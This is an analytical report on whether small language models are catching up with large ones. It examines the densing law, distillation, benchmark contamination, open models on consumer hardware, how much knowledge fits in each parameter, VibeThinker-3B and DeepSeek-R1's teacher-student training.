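Xiao and colleagues also estimated that the trend sped up after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, with A rising from 0.0048 to 0.0073 and the doubling time falling from 144 days to 95. They used only MMLU for this comparison so that they could include models from before Llama-1. They attribute the change to more investment and to better open-weight models that other researchers could build on. Both explanations are plausible, but developers may also have started preparing their models for MMLU, which had become a standard test by then.

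### Compressed models

Xiao and colleagues compared five compressed models with the larger models they came from, and only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. This is some evidence against distillation driving the trend, since all five models were distilled. Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B learned from Gemma-2-27B by distillation. Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B came from Llama-3.1-8B by pruning, which means deleting parts of the network, followed by distillation. The researchers suspect that the four models that weren't denser didn't get enough training after compression.

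This is evidence that a developer can't shrink a good model and keep all of its capability per parameter. It's much weaker evidence against distillation itself, because three of the five models were also pruned and the two that were only distilled gave opposite results.

To find out whether a teacher helped, one would compare the student with a model of the same size trained without a teacher, rather than with the teacher itself, as Xiao and colleagues do. Suppose that a model with 8 billion parameters has a density of 2, a 3-billion-parameter student distilled from it has a density of 1.5, and the same small model trained alone has a density of 1. The teacher has made the student equivalent to a reference model with 4.5 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, but the student looks disappointing in Xiao and colleagues' comparison because its density is lower than the teacher's.

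A density calculation would also treat the Qwen3 base models as ordinary models, although they trained partly on text from earlier Qwen models. It also leaves out most training on reasoning traces and most scoring of a student's own attempts, because these happen after the base model is finished. The densing law combines the effects of better data, better designs, longer training and hidden copying in one number, so it can't show how much of the rise in density came from teachers.

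### Weak points in the reference curve

The largest reference model has 0.83 billion parameters. Gemma-2-9B, with a density of about 3, has an effective size of around 27 billion, more than 30 times as large. The researchers checked part of the method on bigger models. They fitted the sigmoid using models below 4 billion parameters, and it predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters fairly well. But that check used the bigger models' measured losses as input, so it didn't test the step that involves most of the extrapolation, which is using the first formula to predict the loss of a 27-billion-parameter model from its size.

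The token assumption also extends the curve beyond the reference models. The calculation assumes 1 trillion training tokens, but the largest reference model, at 60 tokens per parameter, trained on about 50 billion, a twentieth as many. Even 1 trillion is low for a modern model. Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion, so a model can have a high density partly because it trained on more tokens than the reference.

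A different assumption would change the growth rate as well as the level. In the invented example, suppose the reference models had trained on more text, so the data term fell from 0.1 to 0.08. Density would then drop by 13% for a model that scores 65% and by 30% for one that scores 90%. Since later models tend to score higher, density would appear to rise more slowly.

High scores cause another problem because the sigmoid flattens near its ceiling. With the same invented numbers, improving from 90% to 92% multiplies the effective size by nearly five. Above about 94% there is no effective size, since even an infinitely large reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens couldn't reach that score. Xiao and colleagues say researchers will need to keep updating the tests as models approach the maximum. But each update also changes what density means.

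The researchers also fitted their line only to the best models. A record can only go up, so a line through successive records looks smoother than the underlying data, and the paper's R² of 0.91 (a measure of how well a line fits, with a maximum of 1) is less impressive than it sounds. Picking the highest scores also favours models that were lucky or that their developers had tuned for these benchmarks. For most models, the researchers took the scores from the developers' own reports. Still, luck of this kind can't explain a rise from below 0.1 to about 3, a factor of 30 or more, so the rise on these tests is real even if the doubling time is uncertain.

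MiniCPM-3-4B, one of the two densest models in the preprint, comes from ModelBest, which employs some of the paper's authors. It trained on the same body of data as the reference models, which have a density of 1 by definition, yet it scored 3. Longer training or an error in the curve could explain the difference.

Llama-1 was trained on more than 1 trillion tokens but still had a capability density below 0.1, meaning that a reference model could match its score with less than a tenth of its parameters. Xiao and colleagues credit better data for much of the progress since then. But some of that improvement in data may be that the 2024 data contained more of the mathematics, code and exam questions that the benchmarks test.

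### Training for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study this possibility in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean including material relevant to a benchmark in a model's general training, such as multiple-choice questions for a multiple-choice exam. They distinguish it from leakage, where the model trains on the actual test questions, and don't consider it cheating. But it makes comparisons unfair, because a developer who included more of this material will get a better score from an otherwise similar model.

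Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same extra training on task-relevant data before testing it, so that older models got the preparation they had missed. Without this correction, newer models scored higher on MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. With it, old and new models followed the same relationship between compute and score, so the newer models' apparent efficiency on MMLU came from preparation.

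This result is compatible with rising density. The comparison holds training compute constant, whereas density holds the number of parameters constant, and overtraining can raise density without making better use of compute. The result undermines a common explanation of the trend, that each generation of models learns more from the same compute. However, it covers only models released up to 2024, before reasoning traces became a normal part of training.

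The correction can also discount real capability. If someone wants a model for answering exam-style questions, a model with more practice at them is more capable for that purpose. Whether the effect of practice counts as capability or distortion depends on what the score is meant to predict. Preparation for HumanEval probably carries over to other short programming tasks, but probably not to finding a flaw in a large piece of software.

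### Leaked questions

Leakage is less ambiguous. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the problems, despite having only part of each question. They then repeated the test with LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, which came out after the model:

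| Model and test | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer from a partial problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The same model completed 20% of the AIME problems from 2024 and none from 2025, which is hard to explain unless the older problems were in its training data. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems, so it is affected too, though less than the specialised version. Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3.

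The study was prompted by a strange finding from other researchers. They had trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right, and the models' mathematics scores rose. Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training. One possible explanation was that test answers had leaked into Qwen's earlier training data and the new training helped it retrieve them. Another was that Qwen was already so good at mathematics that almost any further training would bring out that ability.

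To decide between them, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, which could not have leaked. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these with correct rewards, but not reliably with random ones. They conclude that leakage was the main cause.

Shao and colleagues, who reported the effect of random rewards, argue instead that the training encourages useful habits Qwen already has, such as working through a problem in code. The arithmetic test doesn't fully rule this out, because those habits have less chance to help with long sums with awkward decimals than with competition problems. Part of the apparent gain comes from learning the chat format used in testing, as Wu and colleagues accept. The base model scores badly on questions in a chat format it hasn't learned, so any training that teaches it the format will raise its score.

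Wu and colleagues also accept that Qwen is strong, though leakage has exaggerated its advantage. After training with correct rewards on the new arithmetic problems, Qwen did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained version, a gain Llama did not achieve. Qwen also does well on the newer problem sets that it couldn't complete from memory.

It is hard to calculate how much contamination distorts the densing law. MATH is one of its five benchmarks, but the preprint's list of tested models doesn't include Qwen, so the finding doesn't directly change its trend line. Xiao and colleagues tested only base models partly to limit this kind of error, but they acknowledge that many developers now include test-like material in general training. They propose using newly written tests. In the invented example, if 5 points of the model's 65% came from leaked problems, its true density would be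 2.3 instead of 3. The leak would inflate its density by about 30%, equivalent to a bit more than a month of growth at the claimed rate. Contamination would have to get steadily worse to produce the whole trend, though it could easily change which model holds the record.

### Frontier performance on a home computer

Another measure of progress is how long the best AI performance takes to reach consumer hardware. This measure needs no reference model or curve. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that a single top gaming GPU costing under $2,500 can run open-weight models that match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

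The scores that Epoch AI collected make it possible to follow one model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and these were the first models for a single gaming GPU to match it:

| Test | GPT-4o | First match | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 49 | QwQ-32B-Preview, 56 (November 2024) | 6.5 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 30 | QwQ-32B-Preview, 32 (November 2024) | 6.5 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 74 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 74 (January 2025) | 8 months |
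| LMArena | 1,343 | Gemma 3 27B, 1,363 (March 2025) | 10 months |

The Artificial Analysis index combines several benchmarks into one score. On LMArena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, so there is no answer key to leak. LMArena also shows the longest delay before small open models catch up. This fits Epoch AI's own warning that developers are more likely to tune small open models for specific benchmarks, which would make the real delay somewhat longer than the benchmarks suggest.

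QwQ-32B-Preview matched GPT-4o partly by using more compute on each question, because it writes long reasoning traces and GPT-4o did not. The model that matched GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro was openly distilled. DeepSeek had trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the outputs of its much larger R1. A short delay therefore doesn't show whether small models are getting easier to build from scratch or large ones easier to copy.

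Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate of a year or less and draws the policy implication that whatever appears at the frontier is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, within that time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a newer finding, from May 2026, that open models lag closed ones by 4 months. The two figures are easy to confuse, but the newer one covers open models of any size, including ones that need a rack of data-centre chips.

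### Two years on the same laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community blog, compares open-weight models over time at a fixed memory size of 128 GB, the amount in the most expensive MacBook Pro from May 2024 to May 2026. At roughly six-month intervals, it selects the best model that fits in that memory and generates at least 5 tokens per second, and reports the model's score on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index.

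| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The improvement is large, and it can't have come from more memory. Memory became about 50% faster, which affects how fast models run but not which ones fit. The index scores don't support the article's summary that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months, because there is no reason to think that a model that scores 20 is twice as intelligent as one that scores 10. Doubling at that rate would also take the score to about 102 by May 2027, on an index that stops at 100. The article predicts 75, which doesn't match its own growth rate.

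The starting score, Llama 3 70B's 10, is also doubtful. yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the index uses tests that are hard for today's models, so models from 2023 all score low and their order is noisy. Llama 3 70B came out only a few months later, so its score may be noisy too. The doubling time would have been 9.4 months if it had scored 8 and 12.2 months if it had scored 12.

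By the article's own rules, the March 2025 entry should not be lower than the previous one, since Qwen 2.5 72B still ran on the laptop. A better model was probably available too. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model released that month, scored 48 on the older version of the index that Epoch AI used, compared with 26 for Qwen2.5 32B and 49 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, released in August. The article attributes the jump from 14 to 33 to mixture-of-experts models. That design explains how a laptop can run a model with 117 billion parameters at a comfortable speed, but much of the rise in scores had probably come already, with reasoning models small enough not to need it.

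The last entry combines several kinds of progress. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token, and it fits in the laptop's memory only because most of its parameters are stored at about 2 bits each. Its score of 47 comes from the full-precision version running on a server. Local copies usually lose 1 to 3 points at 4 bits, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* says this one loses slightly more. Qwen3.6 27B, a dense model from the same month, scores 46 at full precision and takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, compared with 81 GB for the local copy of DeepSeek. On the laptop, the smaller model may well be better.

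Qwen3.6 27B is also the better evidence on density. It has fewer than half as many parameters as Llama 3 70B and scores more than four times as high, without using sparse experts. However, it writes reasoning traces, so some of its advantage comes from using more compute per question. Xiao and colleagues suggested that researchers should eventually compare models by the compute they use on a question instead of by their parameters, which would make this comparison fairer.

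### Prices, compute and private tests

Prices partly reflect this, because a model that writes more tokens costs more to test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collected the prices of running benchmarks on current and past models, and found that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers account for part of that fall, so the part that comes from better models must be smaller. It appears slower than the factor of 10.8 a year implied by a doubling time of 3.5 months.

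The densing-law preprint reports a much steeper price trend. Xiao and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 in December 2022, at $20 per million tokens, with Gemini 1.5 Flash in August 2024, at $0.075. The price fell by a factor of 267 in 20 months, or about 29 per year. They chose the cheapest model that could beat GPT-3.5 and compared prices per token, without adjusting for how many tokens the model needed. By August 2024, GPT-3.5's level of performance was also easy to reach, and many companies were competing to supply it.

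The training compute needed to reach a given capability has also fallen more slowly than the number of parameters. Epoch AI estimates, using its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, that the compute needed falls by a factor of about six each year. If parameters fall by a factor of 10.8 and compute by a factor of 6, the 6ND rule implies that the number of training tokens rises by a factor of 1.8. The two estimates come from different sets of models, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with developers training smaller models for longer.

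All of these rates depend on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares these with private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on. On the private ones, the best open models of any size perform about as well as the best closed models of 8 to 10 months earlier, roughly twice the 4-month lag in Epoch AI's listing. It also finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. If small models lose as much on private tests as large open ones do, frontier performance takes about a year or more to reach a gaming GPU, rather than 6 to 12 months.

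## What small models still lack

Capability per parameter has risen quickly on some tests and hardly at all on others. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the company Pine AI, collected the scores that developers published for open-weight models. He then estimated how much each score rises per month if the number of parameters stays the same:

| Test | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 2.0 points |
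| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.8 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.6 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.03 points |

The SimpleQA figure is based on only 10 models and the others on 25 to 30, so the values are rough. Their order still makes sense, because better training can teach a model a more compact way to solve a type of problem but can't make an arbitrary fact shorter.

### Why facts take up space

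A model can add two numbers it has never seen together, because one method covers every sum. No method gives the year in which a particular university opened, so the model has to store it. Li estimates that storing the year takes about 9 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Even if the model can guess that the year falls between 1500 and 2025, picking one of about 500 years takes nine such answers. A million such facts take at least 9 million bits, whatever the model's design.

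In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store per parameter. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each one a random birth date, university, employer and other details, and trained models from scratch on the biographies. They then calculated the smallest number of bits that could account for what the models recalled. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

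Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. If each of n tokens comes from V equally likely options, the strings contain n log₂ V bits. The amount a model has stored is then

M = n log₂ V + Σ_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct token at position t. With 2,048 options, each token carries 11 bits, and a model that gives the correct one a probability of one half has stored 10 of them. The researchers trained each model on more and more strings until M stopped rising, which happened at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

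The models behind that figure had between 80,000 and 7 million parameters, so applying it to a model with 4 billion means extrapolating almost 600-fold. The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with a different family of models. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the various estimates give:

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 4 billion parameters |
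|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 1.8 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 1 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 0.5 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 0.39 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, parameters cut to 4 bits | 0.7 | 0.35 GB |

The last row matters for phones because the 2 GB copy that fits on a phone stores each parameter in 4 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss at 8 bits but a large loss at 4. They used only one compression method, and newer methods may do better.

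Allen-Zhu and Li guess that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together hold less than 14 billion bits of distinct knowledge, which would fit in a 7-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter. A 4-billion-parameter model could hold more than half of that, about a gigabyte. But Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The two estimates cover different collections of facts and different amounts of repetition, but they are so far apart that neither is a good guide to what a real small model can hold.

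Real training data are also much harder to learn from than clean biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When models saw each fact 1,000 times, the junk reduced the knowledge they stored by only a factor of 1.3. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a text's source, cut the reduction at 100 repetitions to a factor of 2.

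A developer who wants a small model to know one subject well can therefore repeat that subject's facts and leave out most of the rest. A teacher model can help by rewriting each fact in many ways. Llama 2 did this for one of Allen-Zhu and Li's datasets, writing 40 versions of every biography. At 2 bits per parameter, ten million facts of 9 bits each would take up about 1% of a 4-billion-parameter model's capacity, not counting the names they belong to. Small size limits how many subjects a model can cover much more than how well it can know a chosen one, which matters for the knowledge needed to cause biological harm.

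The limit also applies to mixture-of-experts models. In Li's data, a model's total number of parameters is a better predictor of how much knowledge it stores than the number it uses for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than a dense model of the same total size, though it used less than a tenth of its parameters at a time.

### Recall since 2023

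Li tested whether developers have learned to fit more facts into each parameter in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, an April 2026 preprint that he later revised. He wrote 1,400 questions with the help of language models and public databases. Many are about when an institution opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. He sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity by giving them to six models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs in the third tier if Qwen3-32B gets it right and Qwen2.5-7B doesn't. None of the six models could answer the questions in the most obscure tier.

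Li then took 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

score = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

where N is the number of parameters and β₂ is the monthly improvement at a fixed size. He found that doubling the size of a model adds about 4.5 percentage points. If density for facts doubled every 3.5 months, as the densing law claims for capability in general, a model of constant size should gain those 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or +0.0129 a month on a scale from 0 to 1. The measured trend was +0.0013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033.

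That is a tenth of the prediction and not distinguishable from zero. Slow progress is still possible. At the top of the interval, the model size needed for a given level of recall would halve about every 14 months.

The study has one author and has not been peer reviewed, and Li has said that he and his AI agents produced the first version in about four days. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found serious faults. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the code didn't score models as Li's paper described. Correcting both lowered Li's estimate of GPT-5.5's size from nearly 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and changed the method.

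The trend stayed flat when Sturb and LawrenceC allowed for differences between developers and model families, when they left out models that reason before answering, and when they removed the models Li had used to set the tiers. The monthly change was within 0.004 of zero each time.

Another objection is that newer models may refuse more questions, which would hide knowledge they have. The revised version counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so more refusals would lower scores. But the first version penalised wrong answers more heavily than refusals, and it also showed no improvement. The test covers only recall of obscure facts, which is a more serious limit. Developers may have had little reason to improve this recall, so the flat trend may partly reflect their priorities.

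### Reasoning in 3 billion parameters

The strongest evidence that reasoning shrinks better than knowledge is VibeThinker-3B, which the Chinese company Sina Weibo released in June 2026. Its 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor had already beaten DeepSeek R1 on the AIME 2025 maths problems, according to *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025). Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, compare the newer model with much larger ones:

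| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 (maths) | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | OJBench (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 93.2 | 81.9 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |

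On AIME 2026, VibeThinker-3B matches a model more than 300 times its size. But several models score between 93 and 96, so the test no longer separates the best ones. On OJBench, where every model scores much lower, VibeThinker-3B trails Kimi K2.5 by 16 points, even though programming is one of the subjects its developers trained it for. The researchers took most of the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards, so test conditions may have differed.

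To reduce the risk of contamination, Xu and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B on eight LeetCode programming contests from late April to the end of May 2026. These took place after training had ended, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. VibeThinker-3B passed 123 of 128 attempts, compared with 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 122 for GPT-5.2, 111 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 98 for the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. Leaked answers can't easily explain this result. But the test consisted of four attempts at each of only 32 problems, and contest problems reuse a fairly small set of algorithms. GLM-5 beats VibeThinker-3B on every standard maths and programming test that Xu and colleagues used to compare them, so its poor result here suggests that the contests measure a narrow skill.

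Xu and colleagues built VibeThinker-3B from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an Alibaba model specialised for programming. They had "strong teacher models" write several reasoning traces for each problem and kept the ones that passed checks. They trained the model on these traces, first on a broad mixture and then on hard problems with traces of at least 5,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning with verifiers followed, concentrating on problems the model solved about half the time. Finally, the researchers trained it on its own best solutions and taught it to follow instructions more closely.

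The teachers were almost certainly larger than the student, given how good they had to be. The student's scores show that a model with 3 billion parameters can be highly skilled at contest problems, but not whether a small model could have reached that level without teachers. They also don't show how much of the student's skill came from the teachers and how much from reinforcement learning.

Xu and colleagues explain the weaker GPQA result with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that reasoning fits into a compact core because it reuses a few operations, such as searching, checking conditions and correcting errors, while knowledge needs room for every separate fact and concept.

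The GPQA result supports this less strongly than it seems to. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger than VibeThinker and scores six points higher, though it is much worse at maths, and Qwen3.5-9B matches gpt-oss-120b. Li also found the fastest improvement at a fixed size on GPQA. The test mixes reasoning with knowledge that many students of the subject share, so a small model can improve at it considerably. VibeThinker's low score is probably due partly to its older, programming-focused base model as well as its size. Li's test of obscure facts isolates knowledge storage much better.

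### What students fail to learn from a teacher

In 2023, many developers hoped to copy ChatGPT by training open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that the copies picked up ChatGPT's style and became better at following instructions, but fell short on facts, programming and problem solving. Human raters often failed to notice, because the answers sounded right. The paper concludes that a good base model matters more than imitation.

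Part of that conclusion is now outdated. Reasoning traces, verifiers and scoring of the student's own attempts have since made student models much better at problem solving and programming, as VibeThinker-3B shows. The finding on facts has held up better, because a student still needs separate examples for each fact.

Reasoning doesn't always transfer well either. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten Qwen2.5 and Llama models on solutions to 7,500 problems from the MATH benchmark. (The first author is Yuetai Li, not Bojie Li.) In one comparison, the students learned from either long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview or short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B. In another, they learned from either a Qwen2.5 teacher with 72 billion parameters or one with 3 billion. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five maths tests:

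| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short solutions, while larger ones did better when trained on long traces. The Llama models followed the same pattern. Teacher size mattered less for the small students, and some of those differences are too small to mean much. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises a student's average by 0.7 points.

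The 3-billion-parameter student did best when trained on one part long traces to four parts short solutions, averaging 45.9. Li and colleagues also found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than a general model of the same size, which suggests that the general model was limited by a lack of background knowledge as well as by its size.

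VibeThinker-3B supports that reading. It is the same size as the student that struggled and comes from the same Qwen2.5 family, yet it learned from very long traces. Its developers gave it broader training before the hardest examples, and much more training in total. So a small student can learn long reasoning, but it needs more preparation than a few thousand solutions from a strong teacher.

### Search in place of stored facts

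If small models lack facts, perhaps they don't need to store them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has described a race to build a "cognitive core". *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes him defining it as a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". The model would look up facts it hadn't stored.

A laptop can store far more text than a small model can hold in its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li put English Wikipedia at about 4.5 billion words. At six bytes a word, that is 27 GB, which won't fit into the parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model but fits easily on the laptop that runs it. Bojie Li cites work by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval supplied less popular facts that models couldn't recall on their own.

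Small models also seem able to use documents they are given. *Thinking as Compression* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3 models of different sizes condensed documents for an 8-billion-parameter model, which then answered questions from the condensed text. The answers improved clearly as the condensing model grew from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, but only slightly from 4 to 14 billion. The answering model stayed the same size, so the experiment tested only how a model's size affects its ability to condense documents.

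A model also has to detect when it needs to look something up. In Li's tests, small Gemma models gave a wrong answer instead of answering "I don't know" on 89% to 97% of the hardest questions they couldn't answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and mini models did so on only 3% to 4%. The difference suggests that developers can train small models to detect gaps in their knowledge, and that many haven't.

Not knowing what to search for is harder to fix. A chemist with a failed experiment may suspect a contaminant because of something she read years ago about a different reaction. A model without that background could find the relevant page only if it happened to search for contaminants. Sean Goedecke, who writes about software and AI, raises a related objection to the cognitive core. He argues that a model may learn a technique through the examples it has stored, so removing the examples could remove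 the technique too. He adds that good reasoning may need broad concepts that only larger models form, and cites research by the AI company Anthropic that found more abstract internal concepts in larger models.

VibeThinker-3B weakens the second part of this argument for maths and contest programming, where a small model clearly can reason well. The argument remains plausible for areas such as biology or maintaining large software systems, where solving a problem depends on many loosely connected facts.

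In The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again*, Karpathy argues that developers need today's large models to make better small ones. He says training data currently mix knowledge with demonstrations of reasoning, and large models must rewrite the data into a better form. Each generation would then write the training data for the next. Even if that worked, developing a cheap cognitive core would first require expensive models.

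### Longer reasoning in place of size

A small model can also spend more tokens on each question, which helps with problems it can work out but much less with facts it never stored. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without a reasoning mode and found that reasoning raised scores by 2.3 points on average. The gain was largest on moderately obscure facts and disappeared on the rarest, which suggests that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

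Xu and colleagues tested a version that uses more compute. Their model made 32 attempts at each problem, picked out five important claims from each attempt and tried to disprove them, then chose the answer whose supporting claims held up best. This raised its score from 76.4 to 80.6 on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level maths problems, and from 70.2 to 72.9 on GPQA Diamond.

By the 2N rule, 32 attempts by a 3-billion-parameter model take about as much compute as 19 attempts of the same length by gpt-oss-120b, which uses about 5 billion of its parameters for each token. The larger model scored 80.1 on GPQA Diamond with one attempt per question. On that test, extra compute didn't make up for the smaller model's weaknesses.

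Even a single attempt can take a lot of compute if it is long. In principle, a dense model with 3 billion parameters can generate ten times as many tokens as one with 30 billion for the same compute. The advantage is smaller in practice because small models tend to be narrower, so attention to earlier text takes up a larger share of their compute. In a model with a width of 2,000, attention doubles the total compute per token once the text reaches 24,000 tokens.

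Suppose the small model needs 64,000 tokens to solve a problem, the length allowed during VibeThinker's reinforcement learning, and the large one needs 5,000. The small model then uses about 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the large one about 3 × 10¹⁴. But the small model needs far less memory for its parameters, which often determines whether someone can run a model at all, so a user willing to wait longer can use less hardware.

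### Long tasks with tools

Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. Working as an agent is the hardest test for a cognitive core, which would depend on tools all the time. The results for VibeThinker-3B don't show whether it would pass, because Xu and colleagues tested it on maths, programming, science questions and instruction following, but not on long tasks with tools. Their LeetCode test allowed one submission per attempt, and the model couldn't run its program and repair it first.

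Two models with similar scores on single questions can differ greatly on long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 99.8%, and a single mistake ruins the task. Over 100 steps, the first model succeeds 13% of the time and the second 82%.

Agents can recover from some mistakes. A programming agent can run its tests, see a failure and try again, so a less reliable model may still complete the task with more attempts. Retrying works best where verifiers exist, which is also where small models are already strongest. It works badly where a mistake goes unnoticed for a long time, such as when an agent accepts a false claim from a web page and bases later steps on it.

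Token use is another problem for small agents. A model that knows less has to search more often, and each search result adds text that it must keep in context. Fifty results of 2,000 tokens each add up to 100,000 tokens before the model has written anything. At that length, a narrow small model spends most of its computation attending to earlier text, so it loses much of its speed advantage on the tasks where it most needs outside knowledge.

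## Whether small models can reach the same level without a large teacher

VibeThinker-3B's scores don't show how much its teachers mattered, and before-and-after scores don't show this for other models either. According to an October 2026 Hindustan Times article, a small DeepSeek model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. The examples clearly helped, but the small model might have improved by another method. To measure what a teacher adds, researchers have to train the same base model with and without a teacher.

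### One base model, trained twice

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran the best-known experiment of this kind, which it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first had to produce a teacher. It took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning on maths, programming and logic problems. The model made 16 attempts at each problem and a verifier marked them. Each attempt then got a score called its advantage:

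A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ignoring a separate reward for correct formatting. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

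This training raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9% without showing it any worked solutions. DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero. R1, which scored 79.8%, came from a longer process that also used several thousand worked examples, partly to make the reasoning easier to read.

DeepSeek then assembled about 805,000 training examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. An intermediate version of R1 generated roughly 600,000 of them, mostly on maths and programming. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing and translation, and many came from the data used to tune DeepSeek-V3.

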